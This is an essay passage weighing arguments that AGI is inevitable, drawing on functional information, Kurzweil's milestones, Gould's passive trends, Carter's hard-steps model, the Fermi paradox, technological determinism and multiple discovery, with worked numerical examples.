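Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, consider a purely energetic account incomplete and look at what structures can do. They use functional information, a measure introduced by the biologist Jack Szostak:

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard. The rarer success is, the more functional information it takes.

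The function could be gripping a particular molecule, which some short strands of RNA can do. Quanta Magazine (2025) uses the same example. A strand of ten units, each of four possible kinds, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If 1,024 of them grip the molecule at least weakly, F is 1/1,024 and a weak grip represents 10 bits. If only 16 grip it firmly, a firm grip represents 16 bits. If only one has the strongest grip, that grip represents 20 bits, the maximum for a strand of this length.

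The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. Selection here includes anything that makes some configurations outlast others, so the law covers lifeless matter. Wong and colleagues cite minerals as an example. About 20 kinds condensed around ageing stars, and more than 5,900 are now known on Earth. The number grew because new temperatures, pressures and chemical mixtures produced new crystals, and the stable ones lasted.

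The law applies only if selection occurs, so it cannot be used to predict whether selection will occur, what it will favour or how long it will last. When an experimenter keeps only the RNA strands that bind firmly, the survivors' functional information rises from 10 bits to 16 almost by definition. Wong and colleagues accept that mineral evolution almost stops if a planet freezes. Deriving AGI from this law would require showing that something selects for general intelligence and will keep doing so. AI companies arguably do, but because they expect people to pay for it.

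Functional information can also rise while a system becomes simpler. If the function is copying quickly, Spiegelman's test-tube RNA could count as gaining functional information as it shrank. Wong and colleagues explicitly allow for such cases.

Their account of why order exists also differs from that of Hof and 3l4d, who think that order speeds up the growth of entropy. Wong and colleagues emphasise barriers that slow this growth. For example, hydrogen nuclei repel one another, so stars take billions of years to fuse them, and much of the universe's free energy remains available for other structures.

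Functional information is difficult to measure because one has to know how well every possible configuration performs, which Wong and colleagues admit is not feasible for most complex systems. They suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where selection might favour the formation of graphene, a sheet of carbon that could store hydrogen and so help to replenish the methane in the atmosphere. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. However, ordinary chemistry might also make graphene, and the law does not clearly predict that it must be there.

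Genetics provides better evidence for a narrower claim. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) argues that, in a fixed environment, natural selection forces the information a genome holds about that environment to increase. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) reports the same result in digital organisms (programs that copy themselves and compete), but adds that past extinctions suggest information has not always increased. A change of environment can reverse the trend. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) notes that the functional information of an HIV enzyme falls when patients receive drugs against it and rises again as the virus becomes resistant.

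The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch (2025) rejects the proposed law altogether. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, he complains that its proponents offer neither usable definitions nor supporting data. He points out that many parasites have evolved simpler genomes, and that cells with a nucleus use more elaborate machinery than bacteria to make proteins, but don't make them faster or more accurately. In his view, much of the extra complexity accumulated in small populations, where chance outweighs selection and slightly harmful additions can persist. If so, complexity sometimes grows because selection is weak, which is nearly the opposite of what the law suggests.

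The biologist Jerry Coyne largely agrees with Lynch in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), but thinks Lynch understates how many lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms have. Root-Bernstein (2024) had already objected to the law in a letter to the journal that published it, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*.

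According to Carnegie Science, Robert Hazen and Michael Wong's book *Time's Second Arrow* treats evolution as a universal process that began with the Big Bang. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* compares the proposed law to the second law of thermodynamics. But unlike the second law, the proposed law doesn't rule out particular changes that anyone can check for. *Why Does Life Exist?* (2026) offers a more cautious reading, in which the systems that survive tend to be those that kept a range of options available, whether or not they became more complex.

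There may not even be a single scale on which to measure complexity. Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who compares a system that can survive situations A, B and C with another that can survive C, D and E. Neither is more capable overall, though a system that could survive all five would be more capable than both. Likewise, neither a crow nor a chess program is more capable overall. AGI would be more capable than people at intellectual work if it could do everything they can and more, but this ordering doesn't imply that such a system will appear.

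Assembly theory, a related proposal, measures how many steps it takes to build an object when each part can be reused once made. The string ABCABC takes three steps: join A to B, add C, then join two copies of the result. Chance rarely makes many copies of an object that needs many steps, so finding many copies suggests some form of selection. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* presents the theory as a way to detect any evolutionary process, including one that began before genes. Lynch objects that the theory's main equation does not separate the mutations that produce new forms from the selection that then acts on them, and leaves out chance changes in populations. In *Assembly Theory*, Jaeger (2024) thinks the method has merit but provides no new explanation of evolution. If the method works, it could identify a computer chip found on another planet as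 a product of selection, but it could not have predicted that anyone would make the chip.

### Kurzweil's milestones and the Omega Point

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that each stage of evolution produces tools that speed up the next. DNA recorded successful adaptations, brains allowed animals to learn within a lifetime, and computers help engineers design better computers. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he supports this claim with a plot of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that descends towards the present.

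A list of milestones can produce such a line whatever happened in history, because people know more about recent events than distant ones and divide them more finely. Suppose someone picks milestones from a billion years ago, 100 million years ago, 10 million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, which makes a perfect straight line. A scholar in 1500 who chose milestones the same way would have found that history was accelerating towards 1500. Also, no gap can be longer than the time between the gap's earlier milestone and the present, so the gaps have to shrink as the milestones get closer to today.

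Kurzweil answers that he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias. This guards against his own preferences, but people living in the modern era compiled all the lists. Researchers also disagree about the pattern. The Journal of Big History (2024) describes one sequence of stages with a scaling factor of about 4.67 and another with a factor of about 15. If each interval is shorter than the last by that factor, the intervals shrink from four billion years to four years in about thirteen steps in the first sequence and eight in the second.

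Kurzweil has better evidence in the price of computation, because it doesn't depend on a selection of great events. The price has fallen roughly exponentially for over a century, which helps explain why AI has improved so much. But this is a trend in engineering and investment, and a century of it cannot establish a law covering the history of life.

The oldest of these proposals is the Omega Point. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who died in 1955, believed that matter was becoming more complex and more conscious, and that all minds would eventually unite. The physicist Frank Tipler turned the idea into a physical theory in the 1980s and 1990s. He assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. In his theory, life would spread everywhere, draw unlimited energy from the uneven collapse and complete an infinite number of computations before the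 end.

In 1998, two teams measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the dark energy thought to be responsible stays constant, the universe will expand for ever and Tipler's collapse will not happen. Tipler later suggested that intelligent life could find a way to reverse the acceleration, but this is circular because it assumes that life must reach the Omega Point. 3l4d also rejects the Omega Point, on the grounds that order grows only locally.

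### How complexity can rise without a drive towards it

Even if the most complex things on Earth have become more complex over time, that doesn't necessarily mean a force drove the increase. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the least complexity a living thing can have, so it could spread only towards greater complexity.

A random walk with a lower limit shows how this works. Suppose sixteen lineages start at level 1, the minimum. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

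| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The average rises in every round and the maximum goes from 1 to 5, although nothing favours complexity. Gould called this a passive trend. Level 1 is always the most common level or tied for most common, much as bacteria still vastly outnumber animals.

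In a driven trend, lineages well away from the wall would gain complexity more often than they lost it, and the simplest forms might disappear. The biologist Daniel McShea looked for such trends in several kinds of biological complexity. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* quotes his cautious conclusion: "Something may be increasing." Tapeworms grew simpler, losing their digestive system and many of their senses after their ancestors became parasites.

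A passive trend can still reach high levels of complexity. In this model, a single lineage takes 110 rounds on average to climb ten levels and 10,100 to climb a hundred, so with unlimited time and no extinction it would eventually reach any level. But its average level rises more and more slowly, so an accelerating trend would need another explanation, such as feedback. The model also has only one way to become more complex, while real organisms have a great many, most of which have nothing to do with intelligence. The steps towards intelligence may also have been unusually hard.

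McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon described a second way for complexity to rise in *Biology's First Law* (2010). Under their zero-force evolutionary law, the parts of a system with variation and heredity tend to become more different from one another unless selection or another constraint prevents it. They compare this to a new picket fence whose pickets start out alike, but one fades, another cracks and a third loses its paint, and after some years no two match. If two identical parts each change by +1 or −1 at random in every round, the average squared difference between them is 2 after one round and 20 after ten.

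The fence has become more complex in McShea and Brandon's sense, because its parts are more varied, but it does not work any better. Selection can act on random differences, such as those that accumulate between a gene and its spare copy. Whether the result is an eye, a brain or useless DNA depends on later selection. The zero-force law may therefore be true of all living things without making intelligence any more likely than other kinds of complexity.

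### Laws, trends and forecasts

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea of laws of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that a law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, whereas a trend is something that has happened in a particular place and period. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, so anyone projecting it forward has to know those conditions.

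Popper used population growth as an example of a trend that could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later, in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion. According to the Journal of Big History, the trend held from ancient times until the early 1970s, when growth began to meet its limits.

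Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future of society scientifically. What people know strongly influences history, and nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could state next century's discoveries would already have made them. This is an objection to detailed forecasts of how AGI will be built, but a weaker one to the forecast that somebody will build it, because one can reasonably expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution. For decades, for example, chipmakers predicted how many transistors they would fit on a chip before they had worked out how to do it. Popper's argument therefore rules out certainty about future discoveries, but not estimates of their probability.

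Some defenders compare the history of life to the growth of an embryo rather than to a population trend. The futurist John Smart holds that the universe has both unpredictable "evolutionary" processes and predictable "developmental" ones, and that life based on machines is "an inevitable development" on Earthlike planets. He admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". We can predict how an embryo will develop because we have seen many others, and because each inherits a genome that worked for its parents, but we have seen only one planet with life. Popper similarly argued that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly.

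A more modest defence, which is correct, is that a trend lasting billions of years is evidence that it will continue, even if it isn't a law. If all we know is that a trend has lasted four billion years, and we have no reason to think it is near its beginning or end, a common rule of thumb puts the chance that it will end within the next T years at T/(4 billion + T). For a century, that is about one in 40 million.

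A trend that lasts billions of years can pause for millions without ending. If a major step in complexity occurs once every 500 million years on average, the chance of one in any given century is about one in five million. The long record is some evidence that something on Earth will eventually exceed today's most complex systems, provided the planet remains habitable. It provides very little evidence about whether that thing will be a machine or whether it will exist by 2100. Recent progress in AI is much stronger evidence on both questions.

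Even a trend that fits the data well doesn't determine what will happen next. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, a difference too small to detect in most real measurements. After fifteen, they are at about 33,000 and 970. Chaisson thinks his rising line is probably the sum of many curves that level off, and says his data can't show whether people will merge with machines, be overwhelmed by them or live alongside them.

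Others draw conflicting predictions from the same history. Verdon expects intelligence to spread out among the stars, whereas Smart expects it to shrink into ever smaller and denser forms until it resembles a black hole. 3l4d imagines a superintelligence made of people and their information. A civilisation that banned AGI and worked on fusion power, faster aircraft and genetic engineering could also keep Chaisson's line rising for centuries.

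## Whether intelligent life had to evolve

People build computers, so the thermodynamic argument that AI is inevitable holds only if the laws of physics also make a species capable of science and engineering inevitable. Biology and astronomy both offer evidence on whether such a species had to evolve.

### Convergence and contingency

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions, a pattern biologists call convergence. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 separate times (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris adds that the rotating motor many microbes use to swim arose independently in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

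Some intelligence has also evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses use tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny marine worm, so octopuses evolved their intelligence independently. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, long before either group had large brains. Chimpanzees and other apes are weaker evidence, because they inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they share with us.

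Stephen Jay Gould took the opposite view in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some distant point and letting it run again. He doubted that, even in a million replays, "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) lists several kinds of animal that evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). It also describes New Zealand, whose only native land mammals are bats. Evolution there produced flightless parrots, giant snails and a ground-foraging bat, but no toolmakers.

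Lists of examples can't settle the dispute. How repeatable a trait is also depends on how many other lineages faced the same conditions and didn't evolve it, and nobody knows that number.

Even the number of times technology has evolved is hard to interpret. Only one species has built computers, but the first to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche, and researchers still debate whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction. The first technological species on any planet would find itself alone, whether or not it was likely to evolve.

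Gould denied that humans had to evolve, but the argument for AI requires only some species able to build computers. Convergent evolution makes it plausible that problem-solving animals would evolve again. It provides much less support for the idea that they would develop science and engineering, which crows and octopuses have not done.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists have replayed evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral cell. Every day, his group moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, the bacteria's food. The group also freezes samples every 500 generations so it can restart evolution from any of them.

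The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways, including growing faster and producing larger cells. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one of the populations began to use it, after about 31,500 generations, or some fifteen years, and that population then grew several times larger.

The group then restarted that population from 16 points in its history. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made this more likely. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that using citrate was slightly beneficial to the original bacteria, but rare citrate users couldn't compete with cells that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. These improvements then made citrate use harmful for a time. It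 became beneficial again after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* likewise links the new ability to the earlier use of acetate.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the result shows contingency. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* only citrate to eat, it evolved the ability to use it within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so within a week or two on Lenski's mixture when they transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a damaged gene that makes it harder to recover a substance it must export to take in citrate. They argue that if the other strain had been used, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly.

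Their experiments show that the ability isn't intrinsically hard to evolve. But the damaged gene is an accident of history, so the outcome still depended on the genes the bacteria started with, and on one environmental condition, the time between transfers.

The experiment shows that a useful trait can fail to evolve for tens of thousands of generations, even in identical surroundings. It can't show that the trait would never evolve. If each population had a constant one-in-twelve chance of evolving it every 30,000 generations, the chance of success within three million generations would be 1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. But some populations may have evolved in ways that permanently prevent it. The experiment continues and had reached 82,000 generations when it returned to Michigan State University in September 2025, which is still a short time in evolution.

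The citrate result is also weak evidence for or against the idea that intelligence had to evolve. Citrate use takes only a few mutations in a bacterium that already has most of the machinery. Human intelligence depended on complex cells, animals and brains, and nobody can rerun their evolution, as researchers did with frozen bacteria, to see how often they appear.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how likely intelligence was from the time it took to appear. Humans evolved about 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the evolution of intelligence and the life of a star should take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star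 lasts, and that observers exist only on the rare planets where it happened unusually quickly.

He proposed that intelligence requires one or more "hard steps", each with an average waiting time comparable to or longer than the time available. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years, and intelligence requires four steps in order, each with an average wait of 50 billion years. The probability that all four happen in time is roughly

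(5/50)⁴ ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 0.000004.

The division by 24 is there because the steps must happen in the right order. An exact calculation gives about one planet in 260,000.

On the planets that succeed, the steps happen on average at about 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, leaving about another billion, because each step is about equally likely to happen at any time and four of them divide the period into five roughly equal parts. If the average wait were 500 billion years instead, only about one planet in 2.4 billion would succeed, but the average timing on those planets would be almost the same. A successful planet's history can therefore be evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

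Earth's history fits this pattern fairly well. Popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between them at 0.84 billion years. Climate models suggest that the brightening Sun will end complex life in about a billion years, much sooner than Carter first assumed. This allows for more steps than the one or two he proposed, and he later suggested five or six.

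Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for each step's average wait, from a bacterium's division time to ten billion billion years. They then updated those weights using the dates of the steps on Earth, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where every step succeeded.

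For three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), the estimate gave a 99.8% probability that intelligence has less than a 1% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. Without the dates, that probability was 73%. Adding the dates also raised the probability that the chance is below one in a trillion from 49% to 94%.

The most extreme figures depend on the starting assumptions. The dates rule out very short waits, but they are as consistent with a wait of a trillion years as with one of a billion billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tried a much lower limit of 40 billion years on each average wait. Even then, they found only a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving.

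The self-indication assumption reverses their result. It holds that a theory becomes more credible the more observers it predicts, so our existence favours theories on which intelligence is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the assumption would also make it practically certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's starting point and argue that humans may have been unable to evolve until the environment became suitable. The highest human settlements suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Humans could therefore have been likely to evolve and still have appeared late.

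They also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. Competitors may have kept it from happening again, or the lineages in which it did may have died out. For example, complex cells are known to have turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis twice. Biologists long knew only of the first case, which led to plants and most algae. The second occurred about 100 million years ago in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Only three species descended from that event are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had happened.

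Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation. When they assumed that the last two steps had to wait for oxygen, faster steps became more credible, but they still found a better than 60% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. Oxygen also can't explain when life began or when photosynthesis first released oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest other causes, such as cooling oceans. Their account also requires that the environmental changes themselves were likely, which they argue for but can't establish from one planet.

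Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. They do not claim to have refuted the model already. Oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets if they are right, and rare if they are wrong about photosynthesis. Even finding that oxygen is common would show only that intelligence is likely on such planets, and they do not call *Homo sapiens* inevitable.

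### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why there was no sign of visitors from other stars. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) cites evidence that the Galaxy has billions of Earth-size planets at a suitable distance from their stars. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that settling the whole Galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years, while its disk is about 10 billion years old. If toolmaking species were common and long-lived, some should have had plenty of time to reach us.

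*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) describes traces that a civilisation might leave if it spread across the Galaxy, such as radio beacons, probes in our solar system and waste heat from Dyson swarms of satellites around other stars. More than 200 searches since 1960 have produced no confirmed detection, according to *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026). One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

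The lack of signals from other civilisations seems puzzling because people often multiply average guesses. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows the mistake with a simple model. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, 21% of galaxies are empty. A few small factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare, while some very crowded galaxies keep the average at about 100.

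Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges that reflect what scientists know. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Before accounting for the lack of evidence for other civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. These figures depend on how much uncertainty one allows about the origin of life, but being alone in the Galaxy would be unsurprising under a wide range of assumptions.

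Defenders of inevitability can reply that we evolved early. Stars will keep forming and shining for far longer than the universe has existed, so most civilisations may not have arisen yet. This is possible, but many stars in the Galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation with a lead of one billion years over us would have had at least ten times as long as it needed to settle the Galaxy.

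Other civilisations may instead be quiet. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth can't last, and *A Less Terrifying Universe?* considers limits on technology that would make civilisations less visible and less inclined to explore. To explain the silence, such limits would have to stop nearly every civilisation. If toolmakers had arisen on a billion planets and only one civilisation in a million spread across the Galaxy, a thousand would still have done so. Effective accelerationists also can't easily use this reply, because they predict that intelligence will capture ever more energy, which is wrong if civilisations usually stop growing.

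A third possibility is that we have missed the signals. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* points out that searches have covered only a tiny part of the possibilities, and that a signal can be detected only if it passes the Earth while someone is looking. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that radio emissions like ours would be detectable from only about 60 light years away, in a Galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Deliberate beacons would be easier to find, and Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* that ordinary astronomical surveys already limit how many nearby civilisations can be signalling on purpose.

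This reply works better for faint radio signals than for settlers. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52% to 53%. If long-lived civilisations usually spread, finding that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy raises that chance to 99.6%.

How much this counts against inevitability depends on what "inevitable" means. If physical law required toolmakers on every suitable planet within five billion years, they should have arisen on a great many planets by now. The lack of any sign of them is strong evidence against such a law, unless almost all of them stay quiet or die out. It is not evidence against a law that requires toolmakers only *somewhere*, because humans already satisfy it. In an infinite universe, even a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ per planet could be enough to produce them somewhere.

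The silence is also evidence against the claim that toolmakers are *robust*, meaning that almost any planet like the young Earth would eventually produce them. This evidence is a little weaker, because a robust outcome can have exceptions and may take longer on some planets. It would be weaker still if most planets of the right size and temperature lacked something else that life needs.

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations has almost no bearing on the separate question of whether AI can be prevented. It could matter if civilisations commonly stopped or destroyed themselves before spreading, but Sandberg and colleagues find that it mainly suggests that life rarely begins. Humans could be the only toolmaking species in the observable universe and still be unable to stop one another from building AGI.

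## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

The argument from technology starts from the fact that toolmakers exist, however unlikely they were, and that some of them are trying to build AGI. It claims that inventions come in a fixed order and that nobody can refuse one for long. These claims are independent. For example, a society might be unable to refuse anything it discovers and still make its discoveries in an order that depends on chance.

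Writers use "technological determinism" for several different ideas. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three of them in an essay in Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994):

- *Normative* accounts hold that technology seems to run by itself because a society lets efficiency and productivity outweigh its other values.
- *Unintended consequences* accounts hold that inventions have effects nobody planned, such as the suburbs that grew up around the car.
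- *Nomological* accounts hold that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future course, and that society has to adapt to it.

Bimber argued that only nomological accounts, in which past conditions and the laws of nature allow only one future, should be called technological determinism. He excluded accounts based on a society's values, because the society could change them, and accounts based on unintended consequences, because an effect that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

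### Heilbroner's sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic case for a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", with hand-mills coming before steam-mills, steam-mills before hydroelectric plants, and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence was that people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that inventions rarely leap far ahead of existing ones, and that scientists can roughly predict what technology will do decades later.

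He gave two reasons for the order. People can't build what they don't know how to design, and they also need the skill and industry to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but one that does useful work needs large iron cylinders with closely fitting pistons. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still found these hard to make in the eighteenth century.

These reasons show that some inventions must come before others, but they don't fix the whole order. Suppose ten inventions fall into two independent lines of five, and each invention needs the one before it in its line. People could still make the ten in 252 different orders. Heilbroner's sequence also includes steps that may not have been necessary. A hydroelectric plant needs a water turbine and a generator, and neither runs on steam. The steam age helped by building up the engineering industry, but a hydroelectric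 plant depends on steam less strictly than a telescope depends on lenses.

The dates of inventions are even less fixed than their order. Lack of money and a quarrel with his engineer may have stopped Charles Babbage from completing his mechanical calculator as much as the state of metalworking did. Heilbroner describes the machine as "born too soon" for the industry of its time, but in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working calculating section of one of Babbage's designs, keeping to tolerances that Victorian engineers could have achieved.

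Heilbroner conceded that social conditions affect whether a technology spreads. France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the method took hold only in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He limited his claim to societies that try to develop productive technology, and said his evidence made the claim plausible but did not prove it.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

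Someone can predict where technology will end up without assuming that inventions arrive in a fixed order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If AGI is possible, it would presumably be one of these capabilities.

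The conjecture applies only if technological development continues, so it is a much weaker claim than "inevitable". Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody builds AGI and a 0.2% chance that a catastrophe ends technological development for good. Even if the conjecture is true, AGI then arrives in only about 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, of possible histories. The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini note in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Bostrom regarded both continued progress and the feasibility of superintelligence as likely but not guaranteed.

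The conjecture also gives no date, and it can't show that a ban on AGI would fail. If a ban lasted forever while other research continued, the conjecture would be false.

### The Mechanize essay

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already largely fixed the course of civilisation. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

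Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions depend on prerequisites. Nobody could develop electric lighting before learning to generate electricity, for example. Once the prerequisites exist, they say, invention soon follows, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact with each other developed similar technologies.

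Physics helps to explain why Hall and Héroult found the same method of making aluminium. Pure aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000 °C, but it dissolves in molten cryolite, a mineral, at about 1,000 °C, and an electric current can then separate out the metal. These facts would be the same on any planet. They also explain why nobody could use the method on a large scale before there were powerful generators. But physics doesn't explain why people wanted cheap aluminium or paid for the generators.

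Physics determines what works and what each device needs, but the "unavoidable economic incentives" exist only while people want the product and can profit from making it. In Bimber's terms, Barnett and colleagues draw a nomological conclusion partly from normative premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that technological determinism understates the role of institutions and interests, though it credits the view with drawing attention to hard constraints, such as the energy that AI systems need.

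Barnett and colleagues also apply their argument to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. This fits their view, but the supply of computing power depended on what people had chosen to buy, since Nvidia built its business on graphics chips for video games.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, points to other choices in his reply, *Technocalvinism*. Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but if he is even roughly right, the date could vary by decades even with the prerequisites in place.

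### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes their question in *Convergence* (2010): "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Robert Merton found 261 such cases in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science. He thought that even when only one person made a discovery, others were usually close to making it and gave up when they heard the news.

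Multiples, in which several people independently make the same invention or discovery, are good evidence that few inventions depend on one person. If Alexander Graham Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Elisha Gray would probably have introduced the telephone instead, since his lawyer filed papers for a similar design on the same day as Bell's. Multiples are weaker evidence that a different history would have led to the same inventions, because rival inventors usually share much of their history. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus.

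Frequent multiples are also compatible with many missed inventions. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average there is one hand per apple, but several men grasp some apples and nobody touches others. The number of hands on an apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly n hands is

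P(n) = μⁿe^(−μ)/n!

When μ is 1, 37% of the apples have no hands on them, 37% have one and 26% have more than one. If possible inventions were like these apples, multiples would be common, but inventors would still miss more than a third of what they could have found. The table compares this model with Merton's cases.

| Independent discoverers | Model, per 1,000 possible inventions | Merton's cases |
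|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 0.6 | 8 |

The model fits well for two, three and four discoverers, though the total of 1,000 was chosen to match the size of Merton's list. It predicts far too few cases with six or more, probably because some discoveries attract many more people than others. The average, μ, is also uncertain. In a Poisson distribution, the number of threes divided by the number of twos is μ/3, so Merton's figures give μ = 0.85. The number of fours divided by the number of threes is μ/4, which gives μ = 1.33. An average of 0.85 implies that inventors missed 43% of possible inventions, compared with 26% for an average of 1.33.

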